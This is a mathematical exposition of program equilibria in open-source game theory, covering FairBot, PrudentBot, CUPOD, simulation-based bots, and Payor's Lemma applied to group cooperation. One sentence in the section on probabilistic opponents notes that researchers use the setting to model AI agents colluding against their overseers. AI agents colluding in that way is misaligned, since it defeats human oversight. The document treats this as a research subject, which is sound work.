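So far FairBot has searched through proofs of any length. Critch's bounded version of Löb's Theorem, which he posted in 2016 and published in 2019, deals with searches that stop. Write □ₙx for "x has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a sentence about a number k, such as "two FairBots that each search up to k characters cooperate". In outline, the theorem is:

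If ⊢ for every k, □f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is some threshold such that ⊢ for every k above it, p(k).

Here f(k) is the limit on proof length. The hypothesis is still □x → x, but it now has to hold only for proofs within that limit. As a result, the conclusion holds only for large k.

The condition on f comes from the lengths of the steps in Löb's argument. Critch replaces the sentence L with a sentence L(k), which amounts to "if L(k) has a short enough proof, then p(k)". He first proves L(k) for all large k at once, with a general proof whose length doesn't depend on k. A proof for one particular k adds only a few lines that substitute the number, and writing a number takes about as many characters as it has digits. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ has 333 binary digits, so when k is 10¹⁰⁰, the proof of L(k) is only some hundreds of characters longer than the general proof, while the limit is 10¹⁰⁰.

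Axiom 4 also adds length, because it turns a proof into a proof that the proof exists. Critch writes E(n) for the length this second proof may need when the original has n characters. He requires f(k) to eventually exceed E applied to any fixed multiple of the number of digits in k. If E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch and colleagues assume, f(k) only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k, which FairBot's limit, f(k) = k, easily does.

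Two copies of FairBot with limit k are programmed to cooperate if there is a proof of at most k characters that they will. This is the theorem's hypothesis, so they do cooperate once k is large enough. Since they cooperate only after finding such a proof, one must exist within the limit.

Critch also proved a version for programs that differ. It applies to any program that cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit must allow some extra length for opponents with long source code. Any two such programs cooperate with each other if both limits exceed some threshold, even if one limit is a million times the other. Programs that always halt can therefore do most of what the unlimited FairBots could.

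The theorem doesn't give the threshold, so a programmer who sets the limit at a billion characters can't tell from the theorem whether that is enough. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists the open problem of finding an explicit value for two FairBots in some specific proof system and determining how fast it grows with the length of the programs.

Critch and his co-authors also assumed without proof that their proof system could check its own proofs efficiently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a specific version of PA. Its bound on E(n) is a polynomial of degree 16, which is far worse than a linear bound but good enough, because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. The paper also verifies the bounded theorem and FairBot's cooperation in the proof assistant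 Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. Suppose it and FairBot both search proofs of up to k characters. To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove, in at most k characters, that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot. PA can prove this for any particular k by checking every proof up to the limit, but such a proof would be far too long. Duclaux and colleagues showed that a short enough proof would yield a proof, of about k characters, that PA contains no contradiction of about k characters. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy if its searches for these proofs succeed, and defects against both if they fail. In the unlimited game, PrudentBot could avoid the problem by moving to PA+1, but here the difficulty is the proof's length.

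### The same argument for defection

FairBot defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. They call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection".

CUPOD looks like the friendlier program because it defects only when it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against a cooperator. It cooperates whenever it finds no proof of defection, even with some opponents that do defect. A CUPOD that reads proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

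Two CUPODs with a large limit defect against each other. Let A′ be "the first program defects" and B′ be "the second program defects". Their rules are A′ ↔ □B′ and B′ ↔ □A′. These are FairBot's rules with defection in place of cooperation, so every line of the earlier table still holds. A proof that both defect would make both defect. PA can verify this from the code, so by Löb's Theorem PA proves that both defect. Each program finds the proof and defects, and they get 1 each. Neither would have defected without a proof, and the proof exists only because both programs are written to defect if they find one.

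Löb's Theorem applies to whatever outcome the programs make conditional on a proof, regardless of payoffs, which appear in neither the code nor the argument. FairBot does well because its code makes cooperation the action that requires a proof. CUPOD is an example of the "harmful fatalism" that the commenter on abramdemski's post warned against, since it helps bring about a bad outcome when it proves that outcome will happen.

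There is no such circle when FairBot meets CUPOD. FairBot cooperates if it proves that CUPOD cooperates, which CUPOD does only if its own search fails. CUPOD defects if it proves that FairBot defects, which FairBot does only if its own search fails. With unlimited searches, a proof that either search fails would also prove that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA proves everything and no search would fail. So PA has neither proof, and both programs take their default actions. FairBot defects and gets 3, and CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

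This reasoning doesn't work for limited searches, because PA can prove that a particular finite search fails. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome but left the problem open. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their system using symmetry. They designed the system so that swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. A proof that CUPOD cooperates with FairBot then becomes a proof that FairBot defects against CUPOD, which is the proof CUPOD searches for. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though FairBot had found a proof that CUPOD cooperates. That is impossible in a sound system, so both searches fail, whatever the limit.

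Another of these programs, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, this defensive rule makes DIMCID defect against every opponent. That includes CooperateBot, although Critch and colleagues had given it as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose there were a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "DIMCID cooperates" would be provably false, and since a material implication with a false first part is true, "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" would be provable too. DIMCID would find this proof and defect. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, so by Löb's Theorem it does defect, whatever its opponent does.

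Critch and colleagues apply the CUPOD result to institutions that are about to open their rules and records to each other. Two companies may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If each is ready to defect once it can predict that the other will, becoming transparent could lead both to defect, as two CUPODs do. Critch and colleagues suggest that such institutions first change their policies to resemble FairBot's. The advice is reasonable, but it relies on a loose comparison between a company's culture and a search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues thought governments and companies might be closer to their programs than individual people are, but they still did not consider the application straightforward.

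### Opponents that nobody can prove things about

A FairBot that searches all possible proofs in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the length of the proof grows. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. A programmer who already knows the proof of mutual cooperation can put it first, and both programs will then finish almost at once. This works for opponents the programmer expected, but for others the program needs a good search method, and searches become slower as opponents become more varied.

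A faster search does not help if there is no usable proof to find. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if the opponent is something like a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. FairBot defects against such an opponent even if the opponent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards people for writing programs that others can analyse. That incentive has no effect on someone whose only available program is opaque.

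Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments in which each program is told only how likely it is to be facing each of eight known programs. It cooperates if there is a high enough probability that the opponent is one with which it would cooperate. When the required probability was 0.8 and the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. (These figures assume that the short consistency proofs PrudentBot would need don't exist.) A FairBot that works from probabilities can be exploited, because it may have proved the cooperation of a program that it isn't facing. Duclaux and colleagues use this setting to model AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them, which is another case where cooperation is unwelcome.

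The main alternative to proof is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. If two programs do this in the simplest way, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this, the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result.

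When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one program cooperates without running another simulation. With ε at 5%, that takes 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate with certainty. The method needs no proofs and only has to run the opponent's program, so it also works on programs nobody understands.

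The ε-grounded FairBot does give up a little safety, because a player who submits DefectBot will sometimes exploit it. DefectBot gets 3 against it with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. With the payoffs in the table at the start of this section, cooperation yields 2, so a player has no reason to submit DefectBot as long as ε is below one half.

Programs that simulate can cooperate with programs that search for proofs. Let E be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates" and A be "the proof-based FairBot cooperates". Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that □E → A and A → E follow from the code of the two programs. Together these imply □E → E, so by Löb's Theorem PA proves E, and both programs cooperate. PrudentBot has to be modified, because the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1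 can't prove that the ε-grounded FairBot always defects against it. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with high enough probability. With that change, any two of these programs form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate.

With three or more players, simulation may never end. A program that simulates two others starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average, and each of those does the same, so the number of simulations keeps growing if ε is small. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, would avoid this, but if that opponent defects, the program can't determine whether it defected unprovoked or was punishing another player.

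Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on copies of the sequence with numbers removed from the front. Each simulated program has a smaller count than the one simulating it, so the process eventually stops. With a shared sequence, programs of this type can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than they could secure against hostile opponents.

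If each program has only private random numbers, the results are weaker, though the new programs still reach more equilibria than the 2019 version, even with two players. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can reach all the equilibria that Tennenholtz's programs reach by comparing source code. Exactly which equilibria they can reach is an open question.

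## A group of three that cooperates if it knows it would act on its own agreement

The FairBot argument extends to larger groups. Suppose A, B and C each cooperate if they can prove that the other two will. A proof that all three cooperate would give each of them the proof it is searching for, so Löb's Theorem again shows that they all cooperate. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (February 2023) gives a different rule, under which each member cooperates if it can prove that the group would cooperate if the group believed it would. Critch says that Scott Garrabrant inspired the theorem that a group following this rule cooperates. The proof uses a lemma by James Payor.

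### Payor's Lemma in six lines

The lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Löb's Theorem is about an agent that brings about x if it believes x. Payor's Lemma is about an agent or group that brings about x if it has trust in x, meaning that it believes its belief in x would be reliable. PA proves each line of the proof below.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Ordinary logic |
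| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, by necessitation and distributivity |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The lemma's hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3, by ordinary logic |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4, by necessitation |
| 6 | x | Lines 5 and 3, by ordinary logic |

Lines 1 and 2 are the trivial half of the equivalence between trust and belief. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's Theorem, so we could finish the proof there by citing the theorem. We don't need it, because line 5 establishes the trust and line 3 gives what follows from it.

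The proof uses only necessitation and distributivity, while Löb's proof also needs axiom 4 and the auxiliary sentence L. Critch explains the difference by saying that x already has the structure that L was built to provide. He likes to write the hypothesis with its arrows reversed, as x ← □(x ← □x), because it then looks like a line of code that sets the value of x.

Possible-world models give a second proof. Suppose the hypothesis is true at every world of some model, but x is false at a world u. Then trust in x is also false at u, since trust would make x true there. So an arrow leads from u to a world v where □x → x is false, which means □x is true at v and x is false. Since x is false at v, trust is also false at v, so another arrow leads from v to a world where x is false. This contradicts □x being true at v, so x is true at every world.

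This argument follows the arrows two steps and assumes nothing about how they are arranged, so the lemma holds even in K. The single world with an arrow to itself has trust in A without belief in A, but it is not a counterexample, because A is false there. Trust in A therefore does not lead to A, and the hypothesis of the lemma fails.

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic in this proof, compared with about 18 in a proof of group cooperation that starts by proving Löb's Theorem. The ratio depends on how finely one divides the steps. The shorter proof also doesn't assume axiom 4, which matters more because that axiom fails for many kinds of belief.

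For provability in PA, the lemma gives no results that Löb's Theorem could not. PA proves that □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent, so the hypotheses of the lemma and the theorem are equivalent too. They are not equivalent for other notions of belief, so several people have tried to adapt the lemma to agents that are only fairly sure.

The lemma may also be easier to adapt to programs that eventually stop searching for a proof. In a comment under his post, Critch gave a rough version: if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x would make x true", then there is a medium-length proof of x. He had not yet worked out the lengths precisely. The idea is attractive because, at line 2, a short proof of x needs only a few more lines to become a proof of "if x has a short proof, then x". Only line 5 requires writing out the check of a proof, the one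 just given for line 4. The bounded version of Löb's Theorem also has to allow for checking a hypothetical proof that nobody has found.

### Three agents and three proof systems

Let A, B and C now stand for "the first agent cooperates", "the second agent cooperates" and "the third agent cooperates", and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". Each agent has its own proof system, which must contain PA but may have further axioms. □_A X means that the first agent's system proves X, and similarly for □_B and □_C. □_E X means that all three systems prove X, and we read this as "the group believes X".

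The agents follow these rules:

- A cooperates if □_A(□_E E → E).
- B cooperates if □_B(□_E E → E).
- C cooperates if □_C(□_E E → E).

So each agent checks, in its own system, that the group's belief in cooperation would be reliable. By Critch's theorem, if PA proves that the agents follow these rules, then PA also proves E.

To derive this, suppose that □_E(□_E E → E) is true. By the definition of □_E, each of the three systems proves □_E E → E. Each agent's condition is then met, so A, B and C all cooperate, which is E. PA can follow this reasoning, so:

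⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E

This is the hypothesis of Payor's Lemma, with E as x and □_E as □. The lemma gives ⊢ E.

The last step requires □_E to obey the two rules that the lemma uses, and it does. First, the three larger systems prove everything that PA proves, and PA can verify this. Second, if all three systems prove both x → y and x, they all prove y. A larger group needs one more rule for each extra member, but the six lines of the lemma stay the same.

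The members can disagree about arithmetic. For example, let A use PA+1, B use PA, and C use PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". A and C contradict each other, but the sentences that all three systems prove are exactly the theorems of PA. More generally, if the systems add the axioms a, b and c to PA, then □_E is provability in PA with the added axiom "a or b or c". Readers of the post extended this to systems with infinitely many extra axioms by taking one such "or" for every way of choosing an axiom from each system. The theorem doesn't depend on these descriptions of □_E, which only has to obey the two rules.

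The people in a group can all believe x without all believing that everyone believes x. If three colleagues have each read an email cancelling a meeting, everyone believes that the meeting is off, but each may think that the other two haven't seen the email. Axiom 4 then fails for "everyone believes", although □_E does obey it when the members are proof systems that contain PA. Payor's Lemma still applies to a group like the colleagues, provided its members draw the necessary logical conclusions, but the usual proof of Löb's Theorem does not.

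The rules require an agent to cooperate when the condition holds, but they don't specify what it does otherwise. CooperateBot satisfies them because it always cooperates, and a group that includes a CooperateBot will also cooperate. To protect themselves against defectors, the agents need a stronger rule under which they cooperate exactly when the condition holds.

Critch mentions another set of strategies that leads all three agents to cooperate. The proof for those strategies is longer and harder because it involves A reasoning about B's reasoning about C's reasoning, and so on. With the rules above, all three agents reason about the same sentence, E.

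### The proof in ordinary language

A month later Critch published a translation of the proof into words on LessWrong. His term for □x → x is "trustworthiness", which is the property called reliability here. With x as "everyone in the group cooperates", the six lines become:

1. If the group cooperates, it is reliable, because a belief that it will cooperate would be correct.
2. So if the group believes it will cooperate, it also believes it is reliable.
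3. The group cooperates if it believes it is reliable.
4. So if the group believes it will cooperate, it does cooperate. In other words, it is reliable.
5. The group can work this out too, so it believes it is reliable.
6. So the group cooperates.

Only line 3 is an assumption about this particular group. Line 1 is true only because the arrow is a material implication. It sounds odd as a remark about people, since a group that cooperates by accident would count as reliable. Critch points out that reliability is still a substantial claim about a real group, because proof-checking software can have bugs and people can misunderstand themselves.

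Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla each follow the rule and know that the others do. Ann reasons that if all three of them believed everyone would cooperate, then each would believe that the group was reliable, and so each would cooperate. She has now shown that the group is reliable, so she cooperates. Bob and Carla reason the same way.

Ann had to know the rules that Bob and Carla follow and assume that they can take a simple logical step, but she didn't need to know whether they know her rule. Her argument starts by supposing that everyone already believes the group will cooperate, so it doesn't matter how they came to believe it. The rule therefore avoids an endless series of questions about what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carla thinks.

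It also leaves a gap, because Ann can cooperate when Bob does not. Suppose Bob has never been told Ann's rule. He can't show that the group is reliable, so he does not cooperate. Ann knows all the rules, so she reasons as before and cooperates anyway. She is right that if all three had believed that all three would cooperate, they would have done so. But Bob does not believe it, and Ann never checked whether he does. This can't happen with programs that reason in the same system from the same source code, because they can all prove the same things.

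### A shared hope and an assurance contract

No member of a group can bring about the outcome alone, as the sprinkler program can. Each controls one part, which may be worth doing only if the others do theirs. So each member needs some premise about the group before it can reasonably act.

The commenter on abramdemski's post thinks □(□x → x) is the right premise, and would call it "coordination" instead of trust. On this reading, □x → x is a hope for x that the group might share. Once the group finds that it would act on that hope if it had it, the members are coordinated on x, even though nobody has acted yet or has independent evidence that x will happen. By Payor's Lemma, a group that is ready to act on this coordination will bring about x.

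The commenter compares this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to give money to a project if enough others do the same. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally.

Suppose a playground costs $300 and is worth $150 to each of three donors, who can each give $100. There are no refunds if the total falls short. If all three give, each gains $50. A donor who gives when another does not loses $100. All three want the playground built, but a cautious donor may keep the money, and the other two may keep theirs because they expect this. An assurance contract removes the risk. Each donor signs a promise to pay $100 only if all three sign, so a donor who signs alone pays nothing.

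Let x be "all three donors give". Under Critch's rule, each donor gives if they can prove that the group's belief in x would be reliable. One donor with this rule doesn't get a playground built if the others have no intention of giving. But if all three donors have this rule and can prove things about each other's rules, line 3 of the lemma holds and they all give, without anyone having to give first.

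The rule can also work with a lower threshold. Suppose the playground costs $200, and Carla never gives. If x is still "all three give", x is provably false and the playground isn't built, although Ann and Bob could have paid for it. Now let x be "at least two donors give", and let everyone reason in PA. If the group trusts x, Ann and Bob both give, which is enough to make x true. So PA proves □(□x → x) → x, and by Payor's Lemma, x is true. Ann and Bob each gain $50, and Carla gains $150.

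Each donor would therefore prefer to be in Carla's position, but if two of them act on that preference, the playground isn't built. The lemma shows what follows from a set of rules, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt them. In this case, a lower threshold gives the donors less reason to do so.

The analogy with a contract is imperfect because signing a contract is separate from paying. An organiser can count three signatures and then collect the money. Payment depends only on the signatures, so the condition isn't circular, and no theorem is needed to show that the project gets funded. Critch's agents have no separate signing step, so whether each of them acts depends on what would follow if the group believed that they would all act. The lemma is needed to show that this question has a definite answer.

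An organiser can also return the money if a signature turns out to be missing, but the agents have no such protection. If Ann gives because the group would be reliable, and Bob doesn't because he never learned her rule, she loses $100.

Critch's theorem also doesn't cover how the members settle on a proposal. The commenter expects a coalition to work out what it hopes for while it is forming, since no member could have had the details built in beforehand. But in the theorem, E is built into all three rules from the start. abramdemski makes a related criticism, that the strategy is a fixed one for a known game and presupposes a definition of "cooperation".

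The lemma also holds whether or not the proposal is good. Three agents that follow the same rule with "everyone defects" as x will all defect, as the two CUPODs do, so whoever chooses the rule has to judge whether x is worth having.

Critch has suggested that moral philosophers reason in roughly this way about norms. Someone considering a norm, such as asking before entering another person's home, can ask whether people who reflected on it would come to follow it, where their reflection includes this same question. Payor's Lemma shows that similar reasoning can end after a few steps, even though it sounds like an infinite regress. This makes Critch's suggestion more plausible, but it doesn't help identify good norms, because the argument works equally well for bad ones.

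### Cooperating because agreement is impossible

Each agent in Critch's theorem cooperates if it has a proof of □_E E → E, which is a material implication. An agent that could prove that the group will never have a proof of E would therefore also have a proof of the implication, and would cooperate because agreement is impossible.

Payor raised this problem in the discussion under Critch's post and asked whether it was a feature or a bug. Another reader thought it made the rule impractical, because an agent following the rule would cooperate even when it could prove that there was no case for everyone's cooperation, and in most situations that would be self-destructive.

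Payor replies that an agent can never find such a proof. Suppose all three agents follow the rule and reason in PA, and PA proves "E has no proof". Then PA proves □E → E, so all three agents cooperate. This can be proved in PA from their code, so PA proves E and, by necessitation, that E has a proof. This contradicts "E has no proof", so if PA is consistent, it does not prove that statement.

The same is true for agents that don't follow the rule, and for any sentence x, because "x has no proof" implies that PA is consistent.

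The group's cooperation doesn't depend on this strange property, as the reader also worried it might. When all three agents follow the rule, E is true and provable, so both parts of □_E E → E are true. The proof of the lemma starts from this possibility in line 1 and never assumes that E is unprovable.

Payor was not fully satisfied with the reply. He wrote that the construction may work because two oddities cancel out: material implications are true too easily, and PA cannot prove that a statement has no proof. He suspects that the second oddity comes from a poor choice in the formal model, where □x covers proofs of every length. In his view, the lesson of Löb's Theorem is that a system of limited strength can rule out proofs only up to some limited size.

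If that is right, the oddities may no longer cancel in the version with limited proofs. Suppose A cooperates if it finds a proof, within a long limit, that E is true if E has a short proof. Suppose also that C always defects, so E is false and a sound system cannot prove it. PA can prove that E has no short proof by checking every candidate, and the implication follows. If this proof fits within the long limit, A finds it and cooperates with a defector.

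A proof that checks every case is extremely long, but it exists, so a programmer can't make the agent safe just by setting the long limit as high as possible. The limit has to be high enough to allow the argument that leads to cooperation, but too low to allow any proof that agreement is impossible.

### One member who always defects

When searches are unlimited, the reply to the objection depends on the agents' systems. To test this, let A and B cooperate if and only if the condition holds, and replace C with a program that always defects.

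First suppose that all three systems are PA. PA proves from C's code that C defects, so it proves that E is false. Then □E → E is equivalent to "E has no proof". Since PA refutes E, this is equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA doesn't prove. A and B therefore find no proof of the implication, and both defect.

PA cannot prove that A defects, for the same reason it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. transhumanist_atom_understander reports trying a two-player version of the rule against DefectBot and being surprised to need a consistency assumption.

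With PA as the only system, the rule is safe against every opponent. Suppose A cooperates. Then PA proves □E → E, so by Löb's Theorem PA proves E, and since PA is sound, everyone cooperates. This proof of safety uses Löb's Theorem, although the proof of cooperation did not.

Critch's theorem allows the agents to have different systems, as long as each contains PA. So let A reason in PA+1, and leave B and C with PA. A's reasoning is now as follows:

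- C defects, so E is false, and PA can prove that it is false.
- If the group believed E, all three systems would prove E. In particular, C's system, PA, would prove E.
- PA would then prove both E and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.
- PA is consistent, by the extra axiom of PA+1.
- So the group does not believe E, and □_E E → E is true because its first part is false.

A cooperates because it has found the proof its rule requires, but C defects. If the agents are the donors who need $300, A has paid $100 towards a playground that will not be built.

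This calculation shows that the agents in Critch's theorem, which he describes as unexploitable, can be exploited for some choices of systems that the theorem allows. The table gives the results for several combinations, and C defects in all of them.

| A's system | B's system | C's system | A's move | B's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | PA | Defect | Defect |
| PA+1 | PA | PA | Cooperate | Defect |
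| PA+1 | PA+1 | PA | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PA+1 | PA | PA+1 | Cooperate | Defect |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | PA+1 | Defect | Defect |

A is exploited whenever its system can prove that at least one system in the group is consistent. That system doesn't have to be the defector's. In the fourth row, B's use of PA is enough, because the group believes E only if B's system also proves it. When all the systems are the same, Gödel's second theorem prevents A from being exploited.

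In the third and fifth rows, C is the same program and always defects without proving anything. "C's system" is only a label in the rules of A and B. Changing the label from PA to PA+1 changes what A and B do, although C behaves the same.

PA+1 is sound, so A has proved nothing false, and a FairBot that used PA+1 would be safe. But A acts on a proof of a conditional about the group, and a sound system can prove that conditional even when C is certain to defect. Ann made the same kind of mistake when she cooperated without checking whether Bob believed in cooperation.

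The problem goes away if each agent requires a proof of □_E E → E in all three systems, not only its own, so that it cooperates exactly when □_E(□_E E → E). Three agents that follow this rule still cooperate, because the hypothesis of Payor's Lemma follows directly from their code. Against the defector, A now also needs PA to prove the implication. PA can't, so A defects. More generally, □_E obeys the rules behind Löb's Theorem, so if all three systems prove the implication, all three also prove E. One of these is A's own system, so if that system is sound, A cooperates only when everyone else does.

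## Two programs that ask what the other would do if their own cooperation were proved

Critch's rule has every member of a group reason about everyone's cooperation at once. For two players Payor has a simpler rule, which he gave in the discussion under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Let A stand for "the first program cooperates" and B for "the second program cooperates". The first program follows Payor's condition:

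A ↔ □(□A → B)

The second program follows the same rule with the letters swapped. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, whereas a program with Payor's condition needs only a proof that the opponent cooperates if the program's own cooperation is provable.

Suppose Ann and Bob want to move a piano, which takes two people. If they are FairBots, each comes if they can prove that the other is coming. Under Payor's condition, Ann comes if she can prove the statement "if there is a proof that Ann is coming, then Bob is coming." She doesn't first have to show that such a proof exists.

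Payor got the idea by trying to work out what an opponent is thinking, while assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether Payor cooperates, the answer is yes. For example, when Ann thinks about Bob thinking about Ann, she can stop there because she has assumed Bob will conclude that she cooperates.

He hoped this would give results that could not be proved with Löb's Theorem. When the programs search all the proofs of PA, they behave as FairBot does. But the proof that they cooperate is easier, and it works for kinds of belief to which Löb's Theorem does not apply.

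### A proof that uses only K

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B → (□A → B) | Ordinary logic |
| 2 | □B → □(□A → B) | Line 1, by necessitation and distributivity |
| 3 | □B → A | Line 2 and the first program's code |
| 4 | □(□B → A) | Line 3, by necessitation |
| 5 | B | Line 4 and the second program's code |

Swapping the letters gives a proof of A. The proof doesn't use axiom 4, an auxiliary sentence or Löb's Theorem, so it works in K. It also uses only the half of each rule that makes a program cooperate when its condition holds.

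### Fair players and betrayal

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a post from August 2026, puts Payor's condition into words by defining betrayal. Bob betrays Ann if he defects even though there is a proof that she cooperates. Something is "possible" if there is no proof that it is false. A fair player defects exactly when betrayal by the opponent is possible. This is equivalent to Payor's condition because □A → B is false only when A is provable and B is false.

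Under an older definition, given by FairBot's rule, a fair player defects exactly when it is possible that the opponent defects. Löb's Theorem rules out the circle of suspicion this seems to allow, in which Ann stays at home because Bob might, and Bob might stay at home because Ann might. But the post's author found that following the proof didn't help them imagine being a player who decides to cooperate.

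With the new definition, Ann's reasoning takes two steps:

- A fair player never betrays anyone. If there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, the opponent can't be a betrayer, since betraying includes defecting. So the fair player cooperates.
- Bob is fair, so he won't betray Ann. Ann knows this, and she is fair too, so she cooperates.

The first step is line 3 of the table, and the second is lines 4 and 5 with the letters swapped.

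A comment under the post turns the argument into a story about days, in which "there is a proof that Ann comes" becomes "Ann came the day before". In the story, a fair player stays at home only if the fair player came two days ago and the other player stayed at home yesterday.

Suppose Ann stays at home on Friday. Then Bob betrayed her on Thursday, so he stayed at home that day although she had come on Wednesday. But Bob is fair, so he stayed at home on Thursday only because Ann had betrayed him by staying at home on Wednesday. She can't have both come and stayed at home on Wednesday, so she comes on Friday.

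### Two worlds deep

The days are the worlds of a possible-world model, with an arrow from each day to the one before. In general a world may have arrows to several others, but the argument is the same. If A is false at a world w, an arrow leads from w to a world v where □A is true and B is false. Since B is false at v, another arrow leads from v to a world u where A is false. But □A is true at v, so A must be true at u, which is a contradiction.

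If the worlds are levels of imagination, the argument stops at how the imagined opponent imagines the first player. Two levels seemed right to transhumanist_atom_understander because they reason about such problems by imagining the other player imagining them, and then stop. Their earlier proof for the original FairBot needed Löb's auxiliary sentence L and went four worlds deep.

The minimum is less than four, however. Let E be "both FairBots cooperate", so □E → E follows from their code. Let L be a sentence satisfying L ↔ (□L → E). Suppose E is false at w.

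1. L is false exactly where □L is true and E is false. If L is true at w, then □L is false there, so an arrow leads to a world where L is false. Either that world or w itself is a world v where □L is true and E is false.
2. Since E is false at v, so is □E, and an arrow leads from v to a world u where E is false.
3. L is true at u, because □L is true at v. In K4, v has arrows to every world that u has arrows to, so □L is true at u too.
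4. L and □L together make E true at u, which is a contradiction.

This argument also goes at most two worlds deep. The two approaches differ because the argument for FairBot needs L and the extra arrows of K4, not because one goes deeper.

### Larger groups and a shared mechanism

In March 2023 Payor published five ways to write programs that can be shown to cooperate without citing Löb's Theorem. In the first, A cooperates exactly when it is provable that A's cooperation implies B's, written □(A → B), and B cooperates if A's cooperation is provable, written □A. If A's condition holds, then by axiom 4 it provably holds, so A → □A. A's cooperation therefore guarantees B's, and A can prove this, so both cooperate.

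Payor noticed that this version's proof may fail if A might also cooperate for some other reason, such as a rule about Sundays, because A → □A may then be false. His second version replaces A → B with □A → B. B's code implements exactly this condition, so A finds the proof at once and cooperates, and B then finds a proof that A cooperates.

The third version moves the test out of A into a separate mechanism, and the last two apply these ideas to three players. In the fourth version, each player asks what the other two would do:

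- A cooperates if □(□A → (B ∧ C)).
- B cooperates if □(□B → (A ∧ C)).
- C cooperates if □(□C → (A ∧ B)).

The proof removes one player at a time. Suppose there is a proof that Carla comes. Ann's and Bob's conditions then reduce to the ones for two players, so they both come. This establishes the conditional Carla was trying to prove, that the other two come if there is a proof that she comes. So she comes, and so do Ann and Bob.

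The supposition about Carla also has to hold inside the proofs that Ann and Bob look for, which requires axiom 4. Without it the plan can fail, as it does in a model with three worlds where arrows run from the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. Ann stays at home only in the first world, Bob only in the second and Carla only in the third. Everyone obeys their rule in every world, but someone always stays at home. In the first world, Ann's condition depends on the second, where □A is true but Bob stays at home, so her condition fails.

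Critch's rule does not have this problem, because Payor's Lemma holds in K.

The fifth version uses a shared mechanism X, which could be a trusted leader. Each member cooperates if X provably activates (□X), and X follows the rule X ↔ □(□X → (A ∧ B ∧ C)). The conditional □X → (A ∧ B ∧ C) follows from the members' code, so it is provable and X activates.

Leaving a group's checking to one process gives the simplest proof, but Payor did not clearly prefer it, because such a group is easier to manipulate. For real groups, he suggested a few leaders whose reasoning the members can follow. Members would also build trust in one another and raise the alarm if they could not tell how a leader decides.

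After writing these down, Payor noticed that the same mechanism proves Löb's Theorem. Suppose ⊢ □x → x, and let X be a sentence with X ↔ □(X → x). If X is true, then X → x is provable, and by axiom 4 so is X. Therefore x is provable, and by the hypothesis x is true. This proves X → x. By necessitation, X → x is provable, so X is true, and x follows.

Payor wrote that his constructions might be closer to Löb's Theorem than he had thought, and that his explanation of why they went further no longer worked. In a later note he said he thought they were better founded, but still could not explain why.

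### The same program as FairBot

Payor had already shown part of the connection in his comments under Critch's post, where he proved that his condition implies FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B. Line 3 of the first table gives □B → A. For the other direction, suppose A is true.

1. By the program's rule, □(□A → B).
2. By axiom 4, that condition is provably met, so □A. Applying axiom 4 again gives □□A.
3. Distributivity turns step 1 into □□A → □B, so □B.

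A program with Payor's condition therefore cooperates only if its opponent provably cooperates. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit it.

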